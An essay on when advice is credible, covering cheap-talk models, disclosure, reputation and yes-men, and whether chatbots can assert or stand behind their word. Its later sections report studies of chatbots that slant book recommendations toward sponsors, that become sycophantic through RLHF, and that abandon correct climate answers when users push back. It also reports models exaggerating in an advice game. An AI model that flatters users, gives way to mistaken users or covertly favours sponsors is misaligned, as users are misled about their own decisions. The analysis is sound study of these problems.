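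People seem to have a substantial dislike of lying. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-Telling*, combined 90 studies with more than 44,000 participants. Participants typically rolled a die or tossed a coin in private and earned more for reporting a better result. No one could catch an individual liar, so people who cared only about money would all have reported the best result. On average, participants gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. A dislike of lying that strong would be more than enough to keep an indifferent adviser honest.

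But those participants only had to look at a die to know the truth. The studies measure whether people report what they know, and provide little evidence about whether they would work to find it out.

### Telling the hearer about the interest

When an adviser has an interest, the usual remedy is to make him disclose it. In the Crawford-Sobel model this achieves nothing, because the hearer already knows the adviser's bias, b. Knowing it keeps her from being fooled, but it doesn't make more detailed advice from him credible. Outside the model, people often don't know about the interest, so disclosure could help them discount the advice.

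*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment in which participants guessed how much money was in jars of coins after a brief look from a distance. They earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers examined the jars up close and sent a suggestion. Some advisers earned money when the guess was accurate and others when it was high. In one group, the guessers learned that their adviser profited from high guesses.

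Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Those with a hidden interest in high guesses suggested about $20, and those whose interest was disclosed suggested about $24. The guessers discounted the disclosed advice by about $6 instead of $3, but their guesses still rose from about $17 to about $18. Disclosure raised the advisers' earnings and lowered the guessers'. Disclosure may have made the advisers feel that exaggeration was fair, or they may have exaggerated more because they expected a discount.

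These advisers could not refuse the conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, gave advisers that option and found that more of them refused the conflict when they would have had to disclose it. Disclosure then works because advisers would rather have nothing to disclose, and it doesn't depend on the listener discounting their advice correctly. This seems to be the better argument for disclosure.

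Disclosure can also backfire by making advice harder to refuse. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after he revealed his interest, yet felt more pressure to follow his advice. Refusing would have implied that they thought he was corrupt, or would have denied him something he had just said he wanted. The pressure was weaker when the disclosure came from a third party or when people could decide in private.

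A chatbot's user nearly always decides in private, so embarrassment should matter less. But users may still not discount the advice enough. In the index-fund experiment described earlier, disclosing the bank's interest did not weaken the chatbot's influence.

### Whose interest a chatbot serves

A chatbot with no stake of its own can still give biased advice, because the company that runs it can introduce bias. Companies have more reason to do so now than they had a year ago. OpenAI launched advertising in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by the end of August ads were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, according to its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, from October, reports more than 100,000 advertisers to date, 89 countries and more than 1.2 billion weekly users. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads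 to 26 More Countries* reports that there were only 20,000 advertisers in late August.

OpenAI says that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), one system writes the reply. Another turns the conversation into search queries, and a language model reads the chat and suggests advertisements that might fit. If this works as described, an oven maker can pay to appear near the advice about the bakery but can't pay to change it.

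Separating ads from answers doesn't remove OpenAI's interest in the conversation. A woman planning a bakery is worth more to sellers of ovens, leases and loans before a chatbot talks her out of it than after. But this interest could matter only if it influenced how OpenAI trains its models in general, for example by favouring answers that keep people planning and shopping.

In March, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* reported that the advertisements had no effect on its measures of consumer trust. Those measures concern whether people accept ChatGPT's answers, so a subtly biased chatbot might score just as well as an unbiased one. Users of the free version can turn advertisements off in exchange for fewer messages a day.

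A company that earns a commission is closer to the oven supplier's position, since it makes money only if the user buys. When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it charged merchants a fee on each completed sale and said the fee did not affect which products ChatGPT showed. Anthropic has ruled out sponsored links beside conversations with Claude and says it wants Claude to act "unambiguously in our users’ interests".

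*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes an experiment on what happens when a company puts its interest into a chatbot's instructions. The chatbots recommended books, some of them sponsored. When instructed to persuade, they used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for the others.

They also added caveats and warnings to the unsponsored books more often, by 55 points, and described sponsored books at greater length. Outright falsehoods were rare. Without the instruction to persuade, the same kind of chatbot described sponsored and unsponsored books in the same way. A shopper would have had trouble noticing the bias, because a caveat about a rival book looks like honest criticism.

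Users may be able to undo some of this. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that, in tests on twelve language models, a short request from the user removed every model's preference for sponsored products. The remedy did not apply to harmful sponsored products. The user also has to suspect a bias before she thinks to ask.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the supplier's role in the Crawford-Sobel game. Each model received values for t and b, along with the payoff rule, and sent a single message. Some prompts told the model to maximize its own payoff, and others told it that accuracy and honesty were important. A statistical program played the hearer and estimated t from the messages.

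When b was zero, every model reported t exactly. When b was positive, the models mostly reported t + b. At b = 0.01, 99.5% of their reports were within 0.002 of that sum, so even the models told to be honest were exaggerating. But the exaggeration was so regular that it hid almost nothing. On a scale where 1 means that the hearer learns everything, the messages scored 0.82 at b = 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the most informative equilibrium. These averages exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which too often ignored the required format.

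This helps the hearer, up to a point. If the woman knew that her adviser always added $12,000, she could subtract it. Even if she took the figure at face value, she would be off by $12,000, which is less than the $18,800 error she could expect from a supplier who played the game as theory predicts.

Lack of skill doesn't fully explain the models' openness. When the researchers told them how many ranges the equilibrium had, the four reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, named a correct range in 20 to 99% of their messages. The other four almost never did. Yet the hint made the models' own results worse in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias, because the statistical hearer had already learned to correct for exaggeration and vagueness gained them nothing. Hasani Balyani and colleagues accept that their results don't show what the models would do where vagueness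 would help them. The results also don't cover an indifferent adviser, since a model with b = 0 had the same interest as the hearer.

The statistical hearer also had an advantage that few people have, because it learned to interpret each model's messages from many examples paired with the true values of t. Someone who asks a shop's chatbot about ovens sees one answer and usually neither the right amount nor the instructions that set b.

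## Reputation and the wish for approval

A person who deals with one adviser for long enough can learn to interpret him, much as that statistical hearer learned to interpret the models. She compares his advice with what she later finds out was true, and after enough cases she knows how far to trust him. If he knows she is keeping track, he also has something to lose.

Reputation can make advice credible only if the adviser stays around and people can recognize him, so that a mistake in March counts against his advice in June. People also have to find out whether he was right, and then remember it or tell one another. A village doctor meets these conditions fairly well. Before review sites let customers warn each other, a restaurant beside a railway station could serve bad food for years, because its customers weren't coming back anyway. Advice against a plan is often impossible to check,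 because nobody learns how an abandoned plan would have turned out.

### Honesty as an investment

Joel Sobel, one of the two economists behind the oven supplier's model, later studied a hearer who is unsure of an adviser's motives. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) describes how someone becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information. Even an adviser who cares nothing for the hearer can benefit from doing this, since honest advice now makes her believe him later. But sometimes he gains more by using her trust to mislead her.

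Suppose an accountant earns $2,000 a year from a client. At any time he could put her savings into a worthless fund and collect a $15,000 commission, but she would find out and leave. He does better to stay honest while he expects at least eight more years of fees, worth $16,000, but to cheat once only seven years remain, worth $14,000. Until then the client can't tell him from an honest accountant. His clean record is good evidence that he is competent, but weaker evidence that he would resist a temptation larger than any he has faced.

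Reputation would not keep the accountant honest if the client knew for certain that he was selfish and knew when he would retire. He would cheat in his last year, so she wouldn't trust him then. He would therefore have no trust to protect in the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Kreps and Wilson (1982) found in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* that reputation can matter in games of this kind once players are even slightly unsure of each other's motives. As long as the client thinks he might be honest, a selfish accountant gains by acting as an honest one would.

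### When a true objection looks like bias

So reputation can make a bad adviser behave well, at least for a while. Sobel assumed that a good adviser simply tells the truth. Morris (2001) dropped that assumption in *Political Correctness* and found that reputation can make a good adviser lie.

Morris's main example is a social scientist who has concluded that affirmative action is a poor way to fight racism. She isn't racist, but a racist would give the same advice, so she would lose some of the policy maker's trust by giving it. She may recommend affirmative action instead, even if she cares only about good policy, because she wants him to listen to her on other subjects later.

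The woman's friend could be in the same position. Suppose the woman thinks there is a 10% chance that her friend is envious and would object to any plan. An honest friend judges plans correctly four times in five and says what she thinks, and good and bad plans are equally common. The woman's trust then changes as follows:

| What the friend does | What happens to the bakery | Chance that she is honest (90% before) |
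|---|---|---|
| Approves | Anything | 100% |
| Objects | It opens and fails | 88% |
| Objects | It never opens | 82% |
| Objects | It opens and thrives | 64% |

The friend loses trust by objecting even when events prove her right, because an envious friend would have objected too. Morris proves that whenever advice conveys any information, giving the message a biased adviser prefers lowers the speaker's reputation, whatever turns out to be true. The third row is specific to advice against doing something, where if the woman listens, her friend never gets even the partial credit of having been right.

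If the friend cares enough about her reputation, she will approve of plans that she thinks are bad. An objection then becomes a stronger sign of envy, so objecting damages her reputation even more. Eventually the envious friend stops objecting too, because nobody would believe her, and approval is no longer evidence that a plan is good.

The effect may need extreme conditions, though. If we use the numbers above and assume that an envious friend always objects, Morris's formulas imply that the honest friend would hide her view only if the next decision mattered to her about 85 times as much as the bakery. If the woman thought envy as likely as honesty, it would have to matter about 12 times as much. But this friend cares about her reputation only because she wants to give useful advice later. Most people also dislike being thought envious, so they might keep quiet even if the next decision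 mattered much less.

Reputation also restrains biased advisers and helps hearers find out who is biased. Any of these effects can outweigh the others, depending on the circumstances, so Morris doesn't conclude that reputation is harmful on balance.

Which message looks biased depends on what the hearer suspects. If the woman suspects a consultant of flattering clients to win more work, his praise looks biased, so an honest consultant may object more than he should. Chen and Ishida (2015), in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, describe circumstances in which unbiased experts deliberately take the unpopular side for the sake of their reputation.

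An experiment at Florida State University shows reputation working in this direction. In *Fool Me Once*, Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020) put participants in groups of five investors and one adviser. In each round, an investor could keep 7 points or invest. Investing paid one point for each person in the group who invested, plus the quality of the project, a number from 0 to 5. If the quality was 1 and all five invested, each got 6 points, less than the 7 they could have kept. But the adviser got 10 points if everyone invested in such a project and 2 otherwise. Only the adviser saw an estimate of the quality, which was usually accurate in 80% of rounds. The adviser then recommended whether to invest, and the investors learned the true quality after they had decided.

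In a single round, an adviser would do best to recommend investing whenever his estimate was above zero. Over 20 rounds with the same group, only 12 of 84 advisers consistently did this. Another 44 recommended investing less often, and the other 28 followed no clear rule. In groups that had invested little before they had an adviser, the most successful advisers held back their recommendation only when the estimate was 0 or 1, when investors could not gain. They were more than twice as likely as other advisers to earn above the median.

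In some groups, a program sent the recommendations that were best for the adviser in a single round. Investors in these groups earned less than those with human advisers, and the advisers earned no more. Reputation therefore helped the investors at no overall cost to the advisers.

These advisers held back encouragement because everyone knew that they profited from investment. Nearly every group followed a recommendation not to invest. The experiment suggests that an adviser known to profit when people go ahead can gain by often advising against it. It is not evidence that people gain credibility by keeping criticism to themselves.

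Cooper and colleagues also tried showing investors afterwards which estimate the adviser had received, so they could tell a lie from an honest mistake. This did not significantly change what anyone earned. Giving advisers more accurate estimates did help, which suggests a reputation depends on being right at least as much as on being honest.

### The wish to look able

An adviser whom nobody suspects of bias may still want to seem good at the job. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) show in *Reputational cheap talk* that this wish often encourages experts to say what everyone already expects, although it ought to encourage accuracy.

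Suppose the woman and her consultant both start out thinking that the bakery has an 80% chance of success. Half of all consultants judge such plans correctly 90% of the time and the other half only 50% of the time, and this one doesn't know which kind he is. On average, then, his judgment is right 70% of the time. He studies the plan and concludes that it will fail. Given where he started, the chance of success is now

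(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%.

The consultant's evidence should lower the woman's confidence in the bakery from 80% to 63%, but success is still more likely than failure. If his prediction comes true, she will think it 64% likely that he is one of the good consultants, and if it doesn't, only 17%. So he predicts success, and she never hears the evidence. In this example, a consultant reports his findings truthfully only if the chance of success was between 30% and 70% to begin with.

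This pressure doesn't always lead the consultant to say what the client hopes to hear. He leans towards what the evidence already suggests, so if most new bakeries fail, he may predict failure for a good one. If the woman alone is optimistic, a consultant who expects the outcome to become known has a reason to contradict her. He wants her to find out later that he was right, which is different from wanting her to like his advice now.

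Using a more general version of the model, Ottaviani and Sørensen (1999) conclude in *Professional Advice* that an expert can credibly convey the direction of the evidence but not its strength. The woman might learn that her plan looks bad, but not whether it is slightly doubtful or hopeless. Experts who know how good they are may instead exaggerate. Able experts tend to hold more extreme views, so if listeners expect experts to report their beliefs, an expert may overstate a view to look able.

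### Pay for agreement

An honest adviser fares worse when the truth never comes out and the person judging the advice already has an opinion. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, studied this problem in firms that pay employees according to a superior's judgment.

The blog post *Why Yes Men* explains the model in plain terms. A boss wants to know a number and has a rough estimate of it. An employee can find a better estimate by working harder. If no one will learn anything more about the number, the boss can reward the employee only for coming close to the boss's own estimate.

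Suppose a bakery chain asks an analyst what a new shop would sell in a week, and the manager privately guesses $8,000. If the analyst doesn't know about the guess, he does best to work out the true figure and report it, because the manager's guess is probably near the truth. If he knows about the guess and his research points to $5,000, he will report something close to $8,000. If he knows the guess exactly, he can skip the research.

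The firm could stop paying for agreement, and Prendergast finds that firms may do best to drop such incentives so that employees stay honest. But then the analyst, like the disinterested adviser, has less reason to do the research.

The manager could also keep the guess secret. People who consult a chatbot about their own plans hardly ever hide what they think. They mention that they have found a lovely shop, or ask whether they are right that the rent is reasonable.

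### How training on ratings produces agreement

Developers who train a model on human ratings reward its answers much as the manager rewards the analyst. A rater who doesn't know the right answer can only reward what seems right. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second program, called a reward model, to predict which ones they will prefer. Those predictions serve as the scores in training, so the process works whether or not the chatbot wishes for approval.

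Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a model agree more often with users who are wrong. Suppose that, before this stage, a model agrees with a certain mistake 20% of the time and corrects it 80% of the time, so that the odds of agreement are 0.25. If all agreeing answers have one score and all corrections another, training changes the odds to

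new odds = old odds × e^(β × gap).

The gap is the score for agreeing minus the score for correcting, and β is how strongly training favours high scores. In the standard kind of reward model, the gap is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If they prefer it 60% of the time, those odds are 1.5, and training multiplies the model's odds of agreeing by 1.5 to the power β. When β is 5, the odds rise by a factor of 7.6, and the model now agrees with the mistake 65% of the time. If raters instead prefer the correction 60% of the time, the model agrees only 3% of the time, so a mild preference among raters has a large effect on how often the model agrees.

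The effect is smaller if the model rarely agreed to begin with. If it agreed with the mistake 1% of the time before training, it would do so 7% of the time afterwards.

The strength of raters' preferences also matters. Suppose they choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time against nine corrections out of ten, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is exceptionally good. Raters choose agreement in most comparisons, but its average reward is slightly lower than that of the corrections, so training makes the model agree less.

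Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. They took factual questions and added pressure from the user, such as a remark that the user believed a certain wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. When the researchers had a model produce several answers and kept the one with the highest score, it agreed with users more often on those questions and less often on the rest. A model trained with RLHF also agreed more often overall than the same model before that training.

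So ratings can discourage sycophancy, as they did on most of these questions. But these questions had known answers, and a rater has no such answer to check when the question is whether a bakery would have survived.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might reward agreement with a mistake. Raters may prefer an answer that seems supportive, or they may share the mistaken belief. If the second reason matters, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the question also rates the answer. Shapira and colleagues have not tested this conjecture. If it is right, thumbs-up clicks like those OpenAI used in its April 2025 update are particularly risky ratings, because they come from the user whose belief is in question. Hired raters judging answers to other people's questions would at least have no plan of their own to defend.

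### How often models give way

In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London presented a report on how well AI models handle climate science. The researchers tested up to 33 leading models in 13 languages, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026). Kitson's *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* (2026) reports that the models answered 90% of neutral questions correctly.

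In a separate test, the researchers took questions that 15 of the models had answered correctly and challenged the answers by simply disagreeing, pretending to be experts or arguing from made-up evidence. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that all 15 models gave up a significant share of their correct answers, mostly at the first objection. Repeated challenges lowered accuracy by 31 to 35 percentage points, according to *UNESCO Study Finds AI Models Near Chance on Combined Climate Policies* (EconoTimes, 2026).

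Illingworth then tried the same kinds of pressure on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, in 27 conversations about three false claims. Only ChatGPT gave way, and stopped telling him he was wrong after he said he was a scientist. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the chatbots people use every day may differ a good deal in how easily they give way.

A model should change its answer when the user is right, and this test covered only cases in which the user was wrong. But even when a model always gives way to correct users, its concessions are weak evidence that the user is right if it often gives way to mistaken ones too. Suppose its first answer is right 90% of the time, users are equally likely to challenge right and wrong answers, and the model gives way to every correct challenge and a third of mistaken ones. Out of 100 challenges, it concedes to 10 correct users and 30 mistaken ones, so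 three in four of its concessions are mistakes. That share would be lower if users mostly challenged answers on subjects they knew well.

### What a yes-man's objection is worth

If an adviser likes to agree, his rare objections should mean more. Suppose a yes-man objects to 30% of bad plans and 5% of good ones, while a frank adviser objects to 80% of bad plans and 20% of good ones. The woman thinks her plan is as likely to be good as bad. If the yes-man objects, the chance that it is bad is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05), or 86%. The other figures follow in the same way:

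| | Yes-man | Frank adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the plan is bad after an objection | 86% | 80% |
| Chance that the plan is good after approval | 58% | 80% |
| Share of all plans judged correctly | 62.5% | 80% |

The yes-man's objection is slightly more credible than the frank adviser's, for much the same reason that the oven supplier is more informative when he recommends spending little. But the yes-man's approval is little more informative than a coin toss, and he nearly always gives it. He approves 70% of bad plans. A woman who always did what her adviser said would do better with the yes-man than with the frank adviser only if giving up a good plan harmed her more than about 3.3 times as much as going ahead with a bad one.

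The yes-man's objection is strong evidence only because he objects to bad plans six times as often as to good ones. That ratio can shrink when the user asks for criticism, because a chatbot that tends to do what the user wants will then find faults in any plan. If it objected to 90% of bad plans and 85% of good ones, an objection would raise the chance that the plan is bad from 50% to only 51%.

A user doesn't have to ask openly for agreement to get it. Illingworth describes showing a chatbot a poem, which it praised. When he told it the poem was trash, it agreed. If the woman sounds worried about the rent, a chatbot that tells her the rent is too high may only be agreeing with her. By Prendergast's reasoning, she would learn more by describing the bakery as a stranger's plan and leaving out her own opinion.

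All of this assumes she knows what kind of adviser she has. If she mistakes a yes-man for a frank adviser, she will be 80% confident in a plan that deserves 58%. To avoid this, she needs to know the adviser's record, and with a chatbot it isn't obvious whose record that would be.

### What a chatbot's reputation attaches to

A human consultant has a reason to protect his record because he suffers if it gets worse. A chatbot also has a record, but the reason to protect it belongs to someone else, such as the company that developed it.

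A single conversation is too short to build much of a reputation, since it normally ends long before the bakery opens or fails. A user who catches a mistake can be more careful for the rest of the conversation, but people talking to the same model elsewhere won't know about it.

A model version is a better candidate, at least as a source of evidence. Every copy of a version has had the same training, so we can learn about all of them by testing one, whereas two consultants at the same firm may have little in common. A version can also build a record much faster than any person because it answers so many people at once.

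But a model's record in one shop may not apply in another, because instructions can change how it behaves, as they did with the chatbots that recommended sponsored books. The record can also go out of date overnight. OpenAI's model was still called GPT-4o after the sycophantic update of April 2025, so people who had found it reliable the week before couldn't tell from the name that it had changed. And since losing credibility isn't bad for the model itself, as Butlin and Viebahn argue, it has no reason of its own to protect its record.

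A company does have such a reason, because it lasts, people know its name, and it can lose customers. But its name covers many versions of its model. When advisers in the *Fool Me Once* experiment moved to new groups, the new investors saw the advisers' earlier results and were less likely to follow those who had given more bad advice. That was sensible, because each adviser was still the same person. When a company releases a new model under an old brand, users may transfer their trust to something that behaves quite differently.

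A company could also earn trust with accurate models and then exploit that trust by releasing one that favours advertisers or keeps people talking. By Sobel's reasoning, this is most tempting when the immediate gain is large compared with the future business at risk. A company with more than a billion weekly users has much future business at risk, but only if users notice the change. It is hard to notice in a single conversation that a chatbot has become slightly more agreeable.

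If users did notice, the company's concern for its reputation could encourage frankness. A developer known for flattery is in a similar position to the advisers who profited from investment, since people would distrust its model's praise. It might gain trust by releasing a model that objects more often, though some users may prefer the flattery.

Outsiders can test models and publish the results, so that users don't have to discover each model's habits themselves. This helps only if the results name the models. The UNESCO report gives a score for each of the 33 models it tested on climate knowledge, but Illingworth points out that it names only two of the 15 models it tested under pressure and gives no separate results for them. A reader could learn from that test that chatbots often give way, but not whether to trust their own chatbot less than another.

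## Standing behind one's word

A published test score gives a reader evidence about a chatbot, as a crash-test rating gives a buyer evidence about a car. Some philosophers think that a person who tells us something gives us more than evidence. If they are right, a chatbot with an excellent record could still lack something that the woman's friend has when she says the rent is too high.

### The assurance view

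Philosophers call this idea the assurance view of testimony. Angus Ross proposed a version in 1986, and Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman developed it in 2005. Moran argues in *Getting Told and Being Believed* that a speaker who openly tells you something takes responsibility for its truth, and that this gives you a reason to believe it. Hinchman describes telling as an invitation to trust the speaker.

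Moran builds on an example of Paul Grice's. Suppose I want to convince a man that his wife is too friendly with a neighbour. I could show him a photograph of the two of them or draw a picture. The photograph is evidence whatever I intend by it, and would be just as good if he had found it on the pavement. The drawing gives him a reason only because I am using it to tell him something and will have to answer for it. On the assurance view, words give reasons in the same way.

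This fits how people treat each other. If the woman asked around about whether her friend is usually right about rents, the friend could feel slighted, because she had given her word and the woman was treating it only as evidence. If the friend had made up her figures, the woman could reproach her in a way she could not reproach a misleading photograph.

Moran thinks an assurance is a good reason only if the speaker is sincere and has done what she should to find out the truth.

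### The woman at the next table

The best-known objection, pressed by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, concerns people who overhear. Suppose the friend never speaks to the woman about the bakery, but tells her own husband in a restaurant that it will close within a year, not knowing that the woman can hear. The friend has given her word only to her husband, yet the woman has as good a reason to believe her as he has. She may even have a better reason than if the friend had told her directly, because the friend wasn't trying to spare her feelings.

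Defenders of the assurance view can answer that if the friend was careless, she has let the husband down, and he, unlike the woman, can demand an explanation. That difference is real, but it concerns what the friend owes and to whom, and doesn't make the rent any more likely to be too high.

They could also answer that the woman is relying on an assurance meant for someone else. But if she had read the same opinion in her friend's private diary, the friend would have assured nobody of anything, and the woman would still have a good reason to look at the rent again.

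Another difficulty for the assurance view is why taking responsibility for a claim should bear on whether it is true. A dealer can guarantee a car he has never inspected. His guarantee is a good reason to trust the car only if he is honest and has inspected it, or if repairs would cost him so much that he wouldn't guarantee a bad car. In either case, the buyer seems to be relying on ordinary evidence. Moran's own condition, that the speaker be sincere and have done the work, also suggests that listeners need such evidence. The assurance view seems right about what speakers owe their listeners, but less convincing about why listeners should believe them.

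### Reputation as ordinary evidence

The rival view is that a speaker's responsibility matters because of what she stands to lose. Mitchell Green's account of assertion, described earlier, is a version of this view, on which someone who risks her credibility on a claim probably has grounds for it.

On this view, we reason about speakers as we reason about anything else. David Hume argued in 1748 that we rely on what people tell us because we have found that it usually matches the facts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* sets out the reasoning in steps: this person is telling me something; she, or people like her, have generally been reliable about such things; so she is probably reliable now, and what she says is probably true. A threat to her reputation may help explain why she has been reliable, and it is a reason to expect her to remain so. The view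 has no difficulty with eavesdroppers, because the friend risks her credibility with her husband whoever else is listening.

Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, objected that if trust came from experience, it would be weakest in children, yet it is strongest in them. Perhaps people are entitled to trust a speaker until they have a reason not to. But someone who already has a plan, and reasons for it, has reasons to weigh against a critic's word. So even on Reid's view, the woman needs to decide how much to trust her critic.

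### The argument against chatbots

Either view can be turned against chatbots. The argument runs as follows:

1. To assert something is to be open to sanction for it.
2. Nobody can sanction a chatbot.
3. So a chatbot doesn't assert anything.
4. A person's disagreement counts because she asserts it, and so stands behind it.
5. So a chatbot's disagreement lacks what makes a person's disagreement count.

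Butlin and Viebahn defend the claims about assertion and sanction, but the claim about what makes disagreement count goes further than they do. In a February 2026 essay in The Atlantic, Roy makes the broader charge that nothing a language model says can have consequences for the model.

### Assertion without sanction

Butlin and Viebahn set two requirements for assertion. The speaker's words must have the function of describing how things are, and the people the speaker deals with must be able to sanction it. They argue that a model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement. A model further trained to be correct may meet it, so their argument that today's chatbots don't make assertions depends on the second. They think sanction is essential because assertion is a social practice governed by norms. Schlangen (2025) made a similar point in a lecture: "If it cannot have consequences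 when broken, it’s not a commitment." The consequences can be as mild as someone's annoyance.

Small children are an awkward case. A toddler who answers a question about her day with "zoo!" seems to be telling her father something, but Williams and Bayne point out that losing credibility isn't bad for her in any robust sense. They conclude that assertion comes in degrees, and that toddlers and chatbots are both "proto-asserters", which have only some of the features of full asserters or have them only partly.

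Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, denies that chatbots assert anything, but the argument doesn't depend on sanctions. Human speakers who pass on knowledge in the usual way care about getting things right for the listener, which Almotahari calls a form of respect. We owe the same respect to anyone who shows it to us in a shared activity, because otherwise we would be taking advantage of them. Almotahari argues that since we owe a language model no such respect, it can't be showing us any, and it can't give us its word.

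This may get the order of discovery backwards, because we would want to know whether a language model is disposed to get things right for us before saying what we owe it. On this argument, though, chatbots could fail to be full asserters for some other reason even if Butlin and Viebahn are wrong about sanction.

### How far a chatbot can answer for itself

Butlin and Viebahn's thermometer with a feedback button raises a difficulty for Williams and Bayne, because if a chatbot is a partial asserter because it responds to correction, the thermometer might seem to be one too. Williams and Bayne reply that the thermometer has hardly any of the other features of an asserter. It can't explain its reading or defend it when someone objects, and it can't switch from stating things to asking questions or telling stories. Chatbots do all of this, and they take back claims a user shows to be unfounded.

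Language models may also have something like beliefs. Williams and Bayne cite an experiment in which Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that patterns of internal activity in two Llama models tracked whether a statement was true. When they shifted the activity along those patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true statements as false, so the patterns were affecting what the models did.

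So the claim that "a chatbot doesn't assert anything" is too strong. But this does little to show that chatbots have a stake, because the feature they most clearly lack is the one the argument is about.

### Whether someone else stands behind it

Perhaps a chatbot doesn't need to answer for its words because somebody else does. Philip Nickel compares artificial speech to that of an eight-year-old whose father sends her to buy flour. She places the order, but he is responsible for it. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel likewise hold that programs speak on behalf of the engineers who designed them.

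The comparison works best when an organization has decided in advance to endorse whatever the program produces. Green and Michel imagine a police department whose system issues traffic fines. Williams and Bayne object that no one has made such a commitment for a general-purpose chatbot. The father knew what his daughter would ask for, but nobody at the chatbot's developer has considered whether this bakery's rent is too high.

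In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr argues that we can't avoid holding the chatbot itself responsible. Löhr imagines Alexa 2.0, a home assistant that keeps learning from its owner. If the owner orders chocolate through it and receives socks, Amazon owes her an apology. But if Alexa tells her that the sun is shining when it isn't, or forgets to turn on the oven at six, it would make little sense to resent Amazon, which sold her a device that has to learn and doesn't control what the device tells her on a given day. Yet she can hardly describe what happened without words like "told" and "promised", which imply that somebody owed her something. Löhr concludes that we should either stretch our idea of responsibility to include chatbots or admit that we have no language for what they do, and prefers the first.

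The fact that people talk to chatbots as if they were owed the truth is weak evidence that a chatbot owes anyone anything, because people also thank cash machines and swear at printers. The case for excusing Amazon depends on a device that changes in the owner's home, but a developer that tests a model before release can learn roughly how often it makes a certain kind of mistake, even if it can't predict any single one. We expect a bottling company to pay when a cracked bottle injures someone, even though it can't predict which bottle will crack.

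So the developer can be responsible for a chatbot's mistakes without asserting what the chatbot tells people. That responsibility may be enough for compensation, but it isn't what the assurance view describes, because the developer has taken on a general risk without giving the woman its word about her rent.

### The thermometer in the oven

The argument fails at the claim that a person's disagreement counts because she stands behind it. Suppose the woman sets an oven to 220 degrees and is 80% sure that it is hot enough. She has a cheap thermometer on the shelf, which is right 95% of the time about whether an oven has reached the temperature she wants. It reads too low. The chance that the oven is hot enough is now

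(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 17%.

The thermometer's reading gives her an excellent reason to change her mind and wait before putting the bread in, even though a thermometer asserts nothing and has nothing at stake.

People who deny that chatbots make assertions can accept this. Almotahari suggests that language models might pass on knowledge in the way a reliable clock does. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats conversation with a chatbot as a kind of make-believe, but also connects chatbots with the study of how we learn from scientific instruments. The assurance view is also compatible with this, since it holds that a speaker's word is a special kind of reason without denying that photographs and thermometers are good evidence.

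An adviser's stake matters only because it affects how often the adviser is right. Suppose a woman has two advisers who each object to 80% of bad plans. The first is afraid of looking foolish and objects to only 10% of good plans, while the second doesn't care and objects to 40%. If she thinks her plan is as likely to be good as bad, an objection from the first means it is 89% likely to be bad, and an objection from the second means it is 67% likely. If she learned that the second adviser also objected to only 10% of good plans, because he was careful by temperament, she should believe them equally, even though only the first is afraid of looking foolish.

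*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues against treating chatbots as instruments. It points out that we adjust our trust in them by subject, difficulty and past performance, and argues that this is how we treat a witness, not a source of mere data. But we adjust our trust in anything that can be wrong, including instruments. A cook, for example, makes allowances for a thermometer that reads low near the oven door.

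A more serious weakness in the comparison is that an oven thermometer gives the same reading whether the baker is hopeful or worried, while a chatbot's answer can change when the user merely objects, as the UNESCO tests showed. She would throw away a thermometer whose reading rose a little when she was in a hurry. She can also check a thermometer by putting it in boiling water, but there is no similar test for a chatbot's verdict on a bakery that has yet to open.

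Having nothing at stake does bring one advantage, which is that the adviser has no motive of its own to lie. The philosopher Paul Faulkner has argued that we should be more demanding about what people tell us than about what we see, because people can lie and objects can't. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives the reply that people can use objects to deceive. For example, a shopkeeper could bend a thermometer's needle to sell a new oven. Similarly, a chatbot with no motive of its own can mislead if its developer or a retailer has tampered with it.

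### What is left of the argument

Even without the claim that only assertion counts, the argument has some force when the adviser's record is unknown. If a stranger who tells the woman her rent is too high is a surveyor who could be sued, she can guess that he has probably been careful, even though she doesn't know his record. A chatbot has no such stake, so if she doesn't know how well it judges business plans, she has less reason to change her mind.

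A chatbot can't strengthen its case by giving its word, because it loses nothing by doing so. A doctor who says she would stake her licence on a diagnosis tells the patient something about how sure she is, since most doctors wouldn't say it lightly. When a chatbot writes that it is absolutely certain, the phrase is informative only if that particular model is right more often when it uses it, which somebody would have to measure.

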